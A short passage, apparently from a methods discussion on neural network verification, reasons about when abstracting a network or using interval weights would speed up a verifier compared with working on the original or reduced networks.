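If the verifier is fastest on the original network at every width, abstracting first doesn't save time. If it is faster on one of the two ordinary reductions, abstracting first does save time, but the result doesn't have to be an abstract network. Interval weights would be worth using only if they settled queries that the first three methods could not settle in the same time. The last two methods use the same groups, so the difference between their results would show how much the relations between weights help.
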